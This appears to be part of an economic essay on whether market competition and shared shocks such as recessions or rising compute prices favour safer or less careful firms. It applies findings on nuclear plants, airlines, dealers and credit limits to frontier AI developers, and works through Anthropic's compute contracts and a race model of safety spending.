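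The published version, *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014), uses difference-in-differences. It measures the change in safety over the same period at reactors that were sold and those that were not, then subtracts the second from the first to remove any industry-wide improvement. Hausman found that after the sales, safety improved on various measures and the reactors generated more electricity.

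A nuclear reactor earns nothing while it is shut down for repairs, so an owner who depends on electricity sales has a strong reason to prevent faults. Much of the benefit of prevention goes to the firm that pays for it.

But the sales were not random, and buyers may have preferred reactors that better management could improve. A study like this also can only count events that happen, which is a more serious problem for anyone worried about catastrophes. Suppose the new owners prevented many small faults but raised the yearly chance of a meltdown at each reactor from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000. Fifty reactors running for 15 years would then have had 0.075 extra meltdowns on average, so the records would almost certainly show only the improvement.

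The incentive also depends on the plant making money, because the owner of a plant that barely covers its costs loses little when it shuts down. Hausman (2014) noted in an article for the London School of Economics that some ageing plants might struggle to stay profitable in the long run.

Nancy Rose's 1990 study, *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared American airlines' profits with their later accident records. It found that less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents, especially among smaller carriers. Poor management could have caused both the low profits and the accidents, so the correlation doesn't prove that airlines cut safety to save money.

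More recent research on other companies makes that explanation more plausible. EHS Today's *Are Injuries Still the ‘Cost of Doing Business’ at Some Companies?* reports that Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel found more worker injuries at American companies whose managers were under pressure to meet earnings expectations. They traced the increase to heavier workloads and lower spending. Competition that reduces profits could therefore make an industry less safe even if every firm has good reason to avoid accidents.

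### Separating survival from changed behaviour

The New York study compares garages in different places, so its main result could come from either selection or adaptation. Where competition was fierce, strict garages may have closed or become lenient.

If selection alone is at work, the strictest garages should become rarer while the others stay as they were, whereas if every garage adapts, the whole distribution of strictness should shift. Bennett and colleagues found that 10.9% of garages with no close competitor were among the strictest tenth in the state, compared with 9.1% of the rest. The difference at the lenient end was not statistically significant. This pattern slightly suggests selection, but it would also appear if the strictest garages stayed open and relaxed their standards the most.

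Following the same firms over time is more reliable. *Competition and Anomalies Redux* (Huffman, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) tracked 4,170 American dealers of one car manufacturer from 2017 to 2019. Each year the manufacturer offered two bonus contracts, one with a $40,000 fee and large bonuses per car, and one with a $20,000 fee and smaller bonuses. The researchers calculated what each participating dealer would have earned under the alternatives. Dealers made the wrong choice in 20% of cases, at an average cost of $18,453 a year.

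Mistakes were about 11 percentage points more common in the least competitive local markets than in the most competitive ones. To find out why, the researchers took three steps:

1. They compared each dealer with itself as the competition around it changed, so permanent differences between dealers could not explain the result.
2. They removed the 461 dealers that closed during the three years and repeated the calculation. If competition worked by driving out dealers that chose badly, its effect should have shrunk.
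3. They tested whether dealers were more likely to close when competition was stronger.

The effect did not shrink when the dealers that closed were excluded. With competition measured by the largest rival's market share, the first calculation implied that a dealer would make mistakes 17.6 percentage points more often under monopoly than under perfect competition. Without the dealers that closed, the figure was 18.4. Competition also had no detectable effect on closures. That result would not be enough on its own, because competition could change which dealers close without changing how many do, but the two results together make selection an unlikely explanation. Dealers facing more competition chose better, perhaps because the pressure made them pay closer attention.

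However, three years is a short time for bad decisions to ruin a business, and a longer study might find more selection. Huffman and colleagues also acknowledge that looking only at survivors probably exaggerates adaptation, since the dealers that closed may have been the ones that couldn't improve. Competition didn't eliminate mistakes either, as dealers in the most competitive quarter of the sample still chose wrongly 17% of the time.

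They compare their result with Matthew Backus's study of American ready-mix concrete makers, *Why Is Productivity Correlated with Competition?* (2020). Backus found that plants were more productive where competition was stronger, and that changes within firms, such as better management, explained this better than the removal of unproductive firms. Productivity is a broader measure than one choice of contract, so the two studies support each other. But concrete makers and car dealers both had a financial reason to improve, and neither study measured harm to anyone else.

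### What carries over to AI

Askell and colleagues note that buyers can learn how safe a product is either before its release or from the harm it does afterwards. Learning from harm works only if accidents happen often enough for buyers to tell which companies are careless. A comparison of the industries should therefore cover how often accidents happen, as well as who sees the hazard, who bears the harm and who inspects.

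| Industry | Who sees the hazard | Who bears the harm | How often accidents occur | Who inspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon workplaces | Managers and workers | Workers, and employers through compensation claims | Often enough to compare large employers | Government safety inspectors |
| Emissions testing | The garage, and often the driver | The public | Each false pass does a little harm | State auditors, at least yearly |
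| Nuclear power | The operator and the regulator | The owner, through lost output, and the public in a disaster | Minor faults are common, disasters extremely rare | A federal regulator that can close a plant |
| Airlines | The airline and the regulator, but hardly the passengers | Passengers and crew, and the airline | Rarely, but enough to count over decades | A federal regulator that can ground aircraft |
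| Car dealers and concrete | The firm, if it checks | Mostly the firm itself | Losses recur every year | Mostly the firm's own managers |
| Frontier AI | The developer in part, and customers for everyday faults | Customers and unconnected outsiders | Everyday faults are common, serious incidents few, and a catastrophe has yet to happen | Mostly the developer, and outsiders it admits |

None of the six studies involves a race to release the next product, so they can't show how much a first-mover advantage adds to the pressure on safety.

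The emissions-testing result applies best to AI, because an AI developer also loses sales when it refuses to help with misuse. The result would also apply to outside evaluators if developers could choose the most lenient one. A small number of competitors offers little protection, because in New York the first competitor had the largest effect.

The Oregon result applies only partly to AI developers. They may pay for a smaller share of the harm they cause than Oregon's employers do. Injured workers can claim compensation, but Askell and colleagues noted in 2019 that it was uncertain who would be liable when autonomous systems harm the public. Frontier developers are also both large and fast-growing. In Oregon, injuries were associated with longer survival among large organisations, while high claims costs were more likely to hurt fast-growing ones, so the study doesn't predict whether careless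 AI developers will outlast careful ones.

The nuclear result applies to AI faults that interrupt sales, because a developer that has to withdraw a model loses revenue much as a plant's owner does during a shutdown. However, a nuclear regulator can force a shutdown, while AI developers mostly decide whether their own models stay on sale. The result does not apply to catastrophes, which the study could hardly have detected even in the nuclear industry.

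The airline result is a reason to watch any AI developer that is running short of money. Rose could compare airlines by their accidents over decades of flights, but an AI developer could cut its safety work for years before an accident revealed the cuts.

The findings on how competition changes firms in car dealing and concrete also apply to AI developers, but they don't show whether those developers will become safer. Managers under pressure look harder at whatever is costing them money. At an AI developer, that could lead them to fix a fault that annoys customers, or to shorten a test that delays a release. Either change can happen without any developer failing, as was the case when developers weakened their pause pledges.

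## Working out who survives a shared shock

The studies in the last section compared firms under fairly steady conditions. A shared shock can close several developers that would otherwise have lasted for years. Whether the survivors are the safer ones depends on how much the shock costs each developer and how much money each has available to absorb it.

### A shock that costs everyone the same

Suppose five developers earn 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 a quarter, and a developer closes if its earnings fall below zero. A new cost of 2.5 a quarter for each developer raises the minimum earnings needed to survive, measured before that cost, from zero to 2.5, so the two that earn least close and the other three keep the same order.

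A shared shock sorts developers most strongly when it closes about half the industry. We can measure the sorting by counting the pairs in which one developer survives and the other fails. Of the ten pairs that five developers form, a cost of 2.5 separates six, and a cost of 1.5 or 4.5 separates four. A cost of 0.5 closes nobody and a cost of 5.5 closes everybody, so neither separates good developers from bad ones.

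Even then, an equal shock selects only for whatever made developers profitable beforehand, so it favours careful testing only if testing adds to profit.

### When exposure differs

Most shocks cost some firms more than others. A developer's result, R, can be written as

R = q + Sx + u

Here q is quality, meaning everything that makes the developer profitable in ordinary conditions, and S is the size of the shock. Exposure, x, is negative if the shock hurts the developer more than average and positive if it hurts it less. Luck, u, includes firm-specific shocks such as a failed training run. The formula leaves out the shock's average effect, which lowers every developer's result equally and so doesn't change their order.

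Assume first that quality, exposure and luck are unrelated to one another. The covariance of q and R is then just the variance of q, so

correlation of q and R = σq / √(σq² + S²σx² + σu²)

where each σ is a standard deviation. In words, the correlation is the standard deviation of quality divided by the standard deviation of the result. If all three standard deviations are 1, it falls quickly as the shock grows:

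| Size of shock | Correlation between quality and result | Chance that the better of two developers gets the better result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 75% |
| 1 | 0.58 | 70% |
| 2 | 0.41 | 63% |
| 3 | 0.30 | 60% |

The last column assumes that all three quantities are normally distributed. A coin toss would give 50%, so a shock of size 2 removes about half of the better developer's advantage.

Waiting for more results reduces the effect of luck but not of exposure. If luck is new each quarter, the correlation between quality and eight quarters of results is 0.94 without a shock. With a shock of size 2 that lasts all eight quarters, the correlation is 0.44, because the same developers are exposed in every quarter.

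Safety is only one part of quality, and it may reduce profits. If the correlation between safety and quality is k, and safety is unrelated to exposure and luck, then the correlation between safety and results is k times the figure in the table. If k is 0.3, a shock of size 2 lowers that correlation from 0.21 to 0.12, and if k is −0.3, the same shock moves it from −0.21 to −0.12. So a shock of this kind weakens selection on safety, whether the market favors safer developers or less safe ones.

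The shock has a very different effect if exposure is related to quality. Call the correlation between them c, so that a negative c means the shock hurts better developers more. The formula becomes

correlation of q and R = (1 + cS) / √(2 + S² + 2cS)

For a shock of size 2, this is 0.71 when c is 0.5, the same as with no shock. When c is −0.5, it is zero because the better developers' extra exposure cancels their advantage. When c is below −0.5, worse developers get better results on average.

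### How long each developer can last

A developer with savings can survive a long run of bad results. The number of quarters it can last is its savings divided by its quarterly loss.

Suppose a careful lab normally earns 3 a quarter and a careless one earns 2. During a shock, the careful lab loses 2 a quarter and the careless one loses 1. The careful lab has reserves of 10, so it fails after five quarters. The careless lab has reserves of 40 and could last 40 quarters. If the shock lasts eight quarters, only the careless lab survives, even though the careful one was more profitable before the shock and would have been more profitable again afterwards.

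The careful lab lost only because it was both more exposed to the shock and poorer. The shock cost it 5 a quarter, compared with 3 for its rival. It would have broken even at a cost of 3, and even at a cost of 5 it would have survived with reserves of 16 instead of 10.

The lab was therefore only 6 short, and it could have repaid a loan of that size from two quarters of normal profit, ignoring interest. A lender who knew how long the shock would last and how good the lab was would have made the loan, but real lenders don't know either for certain.

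The lab could also have survived by cutting its loss to 1.25 a quarter. If its safety testing cost 0.75 a quarter, dropping all the testing would have been just enough. Both labs would then have stayed in business, and the shock would have reduced safety through adaptation alone.

### The cleansing effect and its critics

Economists have mostly studied shared shocks by looking at recessions. The cleansing effect is the claim that downturns mainly remove the least productive firms. Ouyang (2005), in *The Scarring Effect of Recessions*, traces this idea to Joseph Schumpeter, who argued in the 1930s that recessions eliminate outdated techniques and products and free resources for better uses.

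*The Cleansing Effect of Recessions* (Caballero and Hammour, 1994) turned this into a formal model. Firms keep creating production units that use the newest techniques, while their older units fall behind. When demand drops, the outdated units are the most likely to become unprofitable, so firms scrap them. But an industry can also shrink by creating fewer new units, which leaves the old ones with less new competition and partly "insulated" from the fall in demand. Similarly, a shock that kept new AI developers out of the market could protect a careless incumbent from a newcomer that would have beaten it.

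The same two economists later became less optimistic. In *The Cost of Recessions Revisited* (1999), Caballero and Hammour concluded that recessions reduce total restructuring over time. In *Creative Destruction and Development* (2000), they associated the slowdown after a crisis with tight financial conditions.

Ouyang notes that output per worker falls in recessions, whereas the cleansing effect should raise it by removing weak firms. The fall doesn't rule out the effect, because a factory with few orders produces less per worker even if nothing else about it has changed, and such falls within firms can outweigh the gain from losing the weakest ones.

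A more serious objection is that limits on borrowing could make resources flow from better uses to worse ones in a recession, as Barlevy (2003) argued in *Credit market frictions and the allocation of resources over the business cycle*. *Natural selection* (Uchida, 2020), a review of research on which firms close, explains the mechanism. Borrowers may divert the money they receive, so lenders lend only if they expect to get enough back. Barlevy assumes that more profitable projects need larger loans. When a recession makes lenders cautious, a good firm may therefore fail to get its large loan while a worse firm still gets its small one.

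This is the case where c is negative, and its assumption fits frontier AI fairly well. The most capable models tend to need the most computing power, so their developers need the most outside money.

A new firm has to find out how good it is by trading. Ouyang's own objection is that a recession can force it to close before it has learned this, so the economy loses some firms that would have become very productive.

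### Whether cleansing survives limits on credit

Osotimehin and Pappadà (2017), in *Credit Frictions and the Cleansing Effect of Recessions*, built a model to test how much credit limits matter. Each firm has a level of productivity and some net worth, and pays a fixed cost every year to operate. It borrows whatever it can't pay for itself. Lenders can't freely check how well a borrower did that year, so they charge more to firms with little net worth, or refuse to lend to them. What happens to a firm then depends on its productivity:

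- The least productive firms close however much money they have.
- Slightly better firms close if their net worth is so low that the cost of borrowing makes it pointless to continue.
- Better firms still would always choose to continue, but have to close if no lender will finance them.
- The most productive firms can always borrow, so they never close for lack of net worth.

In the model, which is calibrated to American data, 8% of the firms that close are more productive than the median survivor, so credit limits remove some productive firms even in normal times.

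The first simulated shock made every firm produce 3% less from the same inputs for a year. The second cut every firm's net worth by 34%, the same share that American non-financial businesses lost in the 2008 recession.

| Shock | Rise in net exit rate (percentage points) | Rise in average productivity | Productivity gain per point of exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower output, no credit limits | 1.44 | 0.48% | 0.33 |
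| Lower output, credit limits | 1.53 | 0.43% | 0.28 |
| Lost net worth, credit limits | 3.5 | 0.82% | 0.23 |

The net exit rate is closures minus openings, and average productivity excludes the 3% fall itself. Average productivity rose in every case, so credit limits weakened the cleansing effect but did not reverse it. The effect was weakest after the financial shock, when closures were spread more evenly across good and bad firms.

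Productive firms in the model also borrow more, as they do in Barlevy's. The results differ because in Barlevy's model the lender decides whether a firm closes, while here most firms close because they don't expect enough profit to continue. Which model is the better guide to an industry therefore depends on whether its firms usually close by choice or because lenders stop funding them.

In the model, firms can't raise money by selling new shares. This is an important gap when applying it to AI developers, because frontier developers do sell new shares, and their survival may depend more on investors' opinions than on the profits they have saved.

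Osotimehin and Pappadà share Ouyang's concern about young firms. In *The ‘cleansing effect’ of recessions* (LSE Business Review, 2017), they write that a young firm's current profits may be a poor guide to its potential, and that helping such firms survive could therefore raise productivity in the long run.

### What happened in real recessions

The fullest evidence comes from *Reallocation in the Great Recession* (Foster, Grim and Haltiwanger, 2014), which used about 2.2 million yearly records of American manufacturing plants from 1981 to 2010. The paper compared a plant one standard deviation above its industry's average productivity with one a standard deviation below it, and estimated how much faster employment grew at the more productive plant, counting closure as the loss of every job.

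| Conditions | Growth advantage of the more productive plant | Yearly productivity gain from shifting jobs between plants |
|---|---|---|
| No change in unemployment | 11 points | 2.1% |
| Sharp downturn before the Great Recession | over 15 points | 2.9% |
| Sharp downturn in the Great Recession | about 12 points | 2.1% |

A sharp downturn here means a state's unemployment rate rose by three percentage points in a year. The percentages in the last column are approximate because the researchers measured the gains in logarithms.

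Recessions before 2007 clearly strengthened selection for productivity, consistent with the cleansing argument. In the Great Recession, selection was about as strong as in a normal year and weaker where unemployment rose more, though productive plants never lost their advantage.

The researchers also found that, across the whole private sector, a fall in job creation explained about a fifth of net job losses in the national yearly figures before the Great Recession and about three fifths from 2008. The rest came from firms cutting jobs or closing. This resembles the case in which an industry shrinks by creating fewer new units and its older units are insulated.

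The advantage of productive plants was largest among those belonging to firms less than five years old. It was about 17 points in normal times, over 25 in earlier sharp downturns and 21 in the Great Recession, though the fall from over 25 to 21 is imprecisely estimated. Foster and colleagues suspect that the financial collapse caused this fall, since it probably hit young firms harder, but they did not test this.

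Domini and Moschella (2018), in *Reallocation and productivity during the Great Recession*, asked the same question about French manufacturers from 2002 to 2013. They compared firms whose productivity differed by one log unit, meaning that one produced about 2.7 times as much value per hour of work as the other. The more productive firm's risk of closing was 30.7% lower in normal years and 29.2% lower in 2008–2010. Its employment grew 8.5 percentage points faster in normal years and 8.0 points faster in the crisis. Both differences between normal and crisis years are statistically significant but very small, so selection for productivity was almost as strong in the crisis as in normal years.

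Productivity dropped sharply within French firms in 2008 and 2009. Weak firms closed and jobs moved to better ones, which made up for part of the drop, but average productivity still fell.

If tight credit weakened selection, selection should have weakened more in industries that depend on outside finance. It appeared to, but the difference from other industries was mostly not statistically significant. When Domini and Moschella counted the crisis as lasting until 2013, the difference became significant for employment growth but not for closures. The French evidence therefore only weakly supports the credit explanation.

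French exporters are a clearer example of exposure. They normally grew 2.4 percentage points faster than other firms of similar productivity, size and age, but this advantage fell to 1.4 points when world trade collapsed in 2008 and 2009. Exporters are on average more productive than other firms, so this part of the shock hit more productive firms harder.

The failures also came late. The share of French manufacturers that closed fell from 8.2% in 2008 to 6.3% in 2009, the worst year for output, and then rose to 9.4% in 2010. Domini and Moschella suggest that some firms may have been determined to stay open, and that many closures recorded early in one year reflect trouble from the year before. Someone who counted AI developers' failures only in the first year of a shock could conclude too soon that it had done no harm.

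Elsewhere the pattern is broadly similar. Uchida finds that less productive firms are generally more likely to close, but finds little sign that this tendency gets stronger in downturns. The main exception is Japan during its banking crisis, where one study in the review found that firms that closed in 1996 and 1997 were, on average, more productive than those that survived.

Lending to "zombie" firms may be part of the reason. A weak bank that admits a loan has gone bad must report less capital to its regulator, so it may lend the failing borrower more money to avoid admitting the loss. An investor with a large stake in a failing AI developer could have a similar reason to keep funding it.

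### Good firms with too much debt

*Evolutionary Theory and the Current Economic Crisis* (Stiglitz, 2010) gives an example in which firms' finances mattered more than their quality. It describes a study of Korean firms that faced bankruptcy in the crisis of the late 1990s. Before the crisis, these firms had been no less profitable or productive than other firms. Their main mistake was to borrow too much, which left them unable to pay when interest rates shot up. Their operations were otherwise sound.

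Stiglitz concludes that many of the firms that close in a recession are good ones, because lenders can't reliably tell a firm whose only problem is its debt from one with deeper problems. New firms are especially vulnerable because they tend to have less cash. He calls selection in recessions "excessively tight" and compares giving a failing firm a second chance to letting a student fail two exams before expelling them. If the conditions that ruin a firm are rare, its performance in ordinary years is a better guide to its value.

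Borrowing too much is a sign of bad management if the risk was foreseeable, but Stiglitz says that nobody could have anticipated the rise in Korean interest rates. A firm that keeps a large reserve also has less to spend on growth in good years, so rivals with smaller reserves may drive it out before the shock that would have ruined them. Stiglitz illustrates this with two species, one that eats many foods inefficiently and one that eats a single food very efficiently. The specialist can displace the generalist and then starve when its food disappears.

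Sound companies can fail in large numbers, as they did in Korea, but the American and French results suggest that this doesn't usually happen in manufacturing. Even in the Great Recession, more productive firms were clearly more likely to survive.

The recession studies offer only limited reassurance about AI developers. Productivity lowers a firm's costs directly, so it helps in almost any downturn, while much of the benefit of safety goes to people outside the firm. The studies also cover many thousands of firms. With only a handful of frontier developers, one badly timed loan could matter more to who survives than a modest correlation between quality and survival.

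### A procedure for AI developers

Given a particular shock, an observer can work out its likely effect on safety in three steps.

1. List exposures. Estimate how much each developer's quarterly earnings would fall, counting higher costs, lost sales and dearer capital. Do this separately for each shock, because a developer can be well protected against higher computing costs and badly exposed to a new law.

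2. List reserves. Count cash, agreed loans and money that a parent company is likely to provide, and subtract debts that will soon fall due. Divide the total by the quarterly loss. Treat future share sales with caution, since the same shock may lower the share price. A rich parent isn't a guarantee either, because it can close a division it could afford to keep.

3. Ask whether exposure or reserves are related to safety. If neither is, the shock mostly adds noise. If careful developers are more exposed or have less money, it selects against safety, even if customers value safety as much as before.

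The length of the shock can change the answer completely. Suppose four developers of equal size include the two labs from the earlier example, here called A and D:

| Developer | Months of testing per model | Quarterly loss in the shock | Reserves | Quarters it can last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 10 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 12 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 40 | 40 |

Before the shock, the developers test for an average of 3.5 months. If the shock ends after four quarters, only C has failed and the survivors' average has risen to 4 months, so the market seems to have favored careful developers. After eight quarters, A has also failed and the average is 3 months. After twelve, only D is left, and it tests for 1 month. No developer has changed how long it tests, and customers' opinions of the testing have played no part.

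The third step is the hardest with so few developers. The latest AI Safety Index covers nine, and with nine, a correlation has to be about 0.67 or stronger to pass the usual test of statistical significance. Looking for a reason why safety and finances would be connected is more useful. A developer that delays its releases earns later, so it may enter a shock with less cash. A developer with a reputation for care may win long contracts from cautious business customers, which would steady its income when demand falls. A careless developer may lose more from new rules or lawsuits.

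If the safety practice itself causes the exposure, every shock of that kind will put careful developers at a disadvantage, and they have a reason to drop the practice before the next one. But if a careful developer was exposed only because it happened to sign a bad loan, the next shock could just as easily ruin a careless developer.

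## Working through a rise in compute costs

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models, is Anthropic's biggest expense. It is probably every other frontier developer's biggest expense too. A rise in its price affects developers very differently because some own their chips, some have fixed a price years ahead, and others pay the current market price. A higher price also gives all of them a reason to use less compute, including for safety work.

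### What happened to prices

Most developers use graphics processing units (GPUs), which cloud companies rent out by the hour. Nvidia makes most of these chips. Rents fell in the first quarter of 2026. According to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), rents for both the 2022 H100 chip and the much newer B200 dropped to about 23% below their January level before recovering in the spring.

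The table combines three sets of prices. The January and August prices come from the data firm Silicon Data, reported in 聯合新聞網's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升*. The September prices come from the trading platform Ornn, reported in 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져* (2026). The November prices come from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

| Rent per GPU-hour in 2026 | H100 | H200 | B200 |
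|---|---|---|---|
| January | just under $2 | – | just under $5 |
| Early August | nearly $3 | – | $5.50–5.80 |
| 7 September | $3.28 | $4.56 | $6.75 |
| 28 November | $2.95 | $6.88 | $9.52 |

The B200's rent roughly doubled over the year, while the H100's rose by about half. Smaller changes in the table may only reflect differences between the indexes. In mid-October, for example, renters were paying $2.74 an hour for an H100 while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Outlets have also drawn different figures from the same Ornn data. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* puts the H100's rise from January to October at 35%, while the Russian report puts it at 54%. The higher figure is probably the gap between actual rents and those expected after a year's depreciation, mistaken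 for the rise.

Some chip rents were falling by the end of the year. In November SpaceX, the parent company of xAI, cut its short-term rents for small groups of B200 and B300 chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026) reports that analysts at New Street Research saw the cut as bringing small customers' prices into line with large customers' prices, not as a collapse. Elon Musk said that rents were falling for groups of fewer than about 5,000 chips but still rising for the large clusters that developers use for training. His company rents out these chips, so his account needs independent confirmation.

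Buying chips became more expensive too. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 cost about $8,565 at its launch in March 2025 and $16,000 in 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*. The increase is partly due to a shortage of memory chips, as manufacturers have shifted production towards the specialised memory that AI systems use. The research firm TrendForce expects supplies to stay tight through 2027.

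Electricity limits how quickly new data centres can open, though its effect on the price of compute is harder to measure. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports that on 18 June the US energy regulator ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users. Anthropic had promised in February to pay for all the grid upgrades its own data centres need, but was still deciding how to treat capacity it leases.

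A developer can also spend more on compute because it uses more. Anthropic's compute bill rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. No rental price in the table rose nearly that much, so most of the increase must have come from using more compute.

Higher compute costs can still hurt a developer's finances. The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026) reports that Anthropic had an "additional" $5 billion of computing costs in the third quarter and that its revenue per dollar of compute fell. That revenue had been $2.08 per dollar in the second quarter, which implies compute costs of about $5.6 billion. For the ratio to fall, third-quarter costs must have been above $8.2 billion, so the $5 billion was probably the increase and the total about $10.6 billion. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974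 million to an operating loss of $567 million.

### How exposed each kind of developer is

For a developer that rents, the immediate cost of a price rise is:

extra cost = compute bill × share bought at current prices × price rise

Suppose four developers each use compute worth 100 a quarter, and prices rise by 50%:

| Developer | Immediate effect |
|---|---|
| Owns its chips, plus spare ones that it had been renting out for 20 | Earns 10 more in rent |
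| Rents 90% under long contracts and 10% at current prices | Pays 5 more |
| Rents everything at current prices | Pays 50 more, or uses a third less compute |
| Cannot legally buy the chips it wants | Has to find substitutes, whatever the market price |

Google and xAI's parent, SpaceX, are the clearest examples of developers that own chips. A price rise doesn't raise the cost of the chips they already have, but they will pay more for the next ones. Google also rents compute, and SpaceX leases it out. According to IT之家's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁* (2026), Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month under an agreement that runs until June 2029.

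Owners also have a less visible cost, the rent they could have earned during the hours their chips spend testing models. When rents double, this cost doubles too, even though their bills don't change.

Anthropic's prospectus is the best source on developers with long contracts. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) puts Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, about half due through 2030. Earlier reports gave lower totals because they relied on earlier drafts or counted only some of the deals.

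A contract at a fixed price protects a developer until it expires, when the supplier can charge the new market rate. But the terms differ a lot between suppliers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) lists them, including these:

| Supplier | Amount | Ends | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | Only after a default |
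| Google | At least $114.5 billion | 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaks the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Yes, with 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

SpaceX can also cancel with 90 days' notice, so the deal offers Anthropic little protection if prices rise. If prices fall, Anthropic can leave and rent more cheaply elsewhere. At full delivery, Anthropic would pay about $3.1 billion a month, or $9.3 billion a quarter, which is close to its whole estimated bill for the third quarter.

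Under the other three contracts, a fall in demand would hurt Anthropic more than a rise in prices, because it owes Google and Amazon minimum payments even if it doesn't use the compute. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* adds that Google, Amazon and Microsoft not only supply Anthropic but also invest in it, distribute its models and compete with it. Fixed prices also depend on the suppliers' finances. Anthropic warned investors that if its suppliers lose their financing, capacity may be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered".

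Anthropic has large reserves to draw on if compute costs rise. According to thezvi, it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Under the terms Anthropic (2026) announced for its November share sale, the company received about $79 billion before fees, and existing shareholders received the rest. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that more than $70 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due within 12 months and more than $450 billion by 2030. With no revenue and no other expenses, Anthropic could meet those payments from its cash, investments and share sale proceeds for a little over two years.

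A rise in compute rents would probably reduce Anthropic's profits without threatening its survival. If Anthropic bought a tenth of its compute at market prices and those prices rose by half, it would pay about $0.5 billion more a quarter. That would nearly double its third-quarter operating loss but equal only 3% of its revenue. If it bought all its compute at market prices, the same rise would add $5.3 billion a quarter, or 31% of revenue.

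Smaller developers are more likely to pay current prices for compute because they have less bargaining power. *Nebius Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (Scott, 2026) reports that the cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand rates for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% from 1 October. Large developers also pay current prices for part of their compute. Anthropic, for example, buys short-term compute when customer demand exceeds its reserved capacity, and this usually costs more per unit.

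Academic researchers and nonprofit evaluators probably belong here too, unless a developer or cloud company gives them access to chips. A price rise could therefore reduce independent testing of AI models even if no developer cut its own testing.

American rules stop Chinese developers from buying Nvidia's best chips, and in November 2026 Washington moved to stop them from using these chips remotely in Southeast Asian data centres. EconoTimes reported that the limits could delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 model, due that month, until 2027, and could stretch the gap between Moonshot AI's releases from six months to a year or more. A shortage mainly delays these developers, because they can't end it by paying more.

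When curbs leave some developers short of compute, prices can fall for everyone else. Parekh (2026) expects the new curbs to free some capacity for American developers in the short term.

These exposures don't correspond closely to safety. The Chinese developers that export controls hold back score low on the AI Safety Index, so the industry's average score would rise if they lost business. But a rise in compute rents would favour owners over renters. The owners include Google DeepMind, one of the top three on the index, and xAI, which is near the bottom. Anthropic, the top scorer, would pay higher rents to xAI's parent company.

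Expensive compute also makes it harder for new developers to enter the market. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) suggests that producers might take more account of safety risks if there were only one or a few of them, because they would be under less pressure to race. It also warns that if much of the economy relies on the same few models, a fault in one of them could do damage in many places at once.

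### Whether expensive compute makes developers safer

With its contracts and reserves, Anthropic is unlikely to fail because of a price rise alone, so the more immediate question is how such a rise changes what developers do. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study this with a model of a race between developers. No developer can enter or leave the race, so their results are about adaptation. It works like this:

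1. Each developer buys compute at a price r and divides it between performance (Xp) and safety (Xs).
2. Its performance is p = B·Xp^β.
3. Its safety is s = A·Xs^α / p^θ. This is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90% chance of no disaster.
4. Its chance of winning the race is its share of all the developers' performance.
5. The winner earns 1 if there is no disaster. If there is one, nobody wins and every developer bears a cost, d.

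A and B set how productive compute is in each use. The exponents α and β set how fast safety and performance grow as a developer devotes more compute to them. The exponent θ measures how much harder a model is to make safe as it becomes more capable. A 1% gain in performance lowers s by about θ%.

Substituting the second formula into the third shows what happens when a developer buys less of everything. If it multiplies both kinds of compute by c, then s changes by a factor of

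c^(α − θβ)

When compute becomes more expensive, developers buy less, so c is below 1. Safety then rises if θβ is larger than α, or

θ > α/β

In that case, less compute means weaker safety work but also a much less capable model, which is easier to make safe. If θ is below α/β, the loss of safety work matters more and a price rise makes a disaster more likely. (The introduction to the paper words this condition the other way round, but the equations and the abstract support the version here.)

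For example, let α and β both be 0.5, so the threshold is 1, and suppose that higher prices make a developer halve both kinds of compute. A 90% chance of avoiding disaster then rises to about 93% if θ is 2 and falls to about 88% if θ is 0.5. Developers would also change how they divide their compute, so Jensen and colleagues solved the full model numerically. They did not prove their claims but tested them on many combinations of values.

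They don't estimate θ, which makes the result hard to apply in practice. They cite a 2022 experiment in which the helpfulness and harmlessness of language models improved at similar rates as the models grew, which suggests that α and β may be close. If so, a price rise would make developers safer only when θ is above 1. A θ above 1 seems more plausible for agents that can break into computer systems than for the chatbots of 2022, but this is a guess.

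The results are less intuitive when the price changes for only one developer. Jensen and colleagues find that a very large subsidy to one developer makes disaster very unlikely, because that developer can afford to spend heavily on safety and its rivals can barely compete. But a moderate subsidy can make disaster more likely, even if it goes to the more careful developer.

Suppose one developer takes more care than its rival because it expects to lose twice as much in a disaster. If the careful developer gets cheap compute, its rival falls behind and cuts safety to catch up, and the careful developer may be unable to make up for those cuts. Giving the cheap compute to the less careful developer is often better, because it relieves the pressure on the developer most inclined to cut safety, and the careful one gives up less safety in response.

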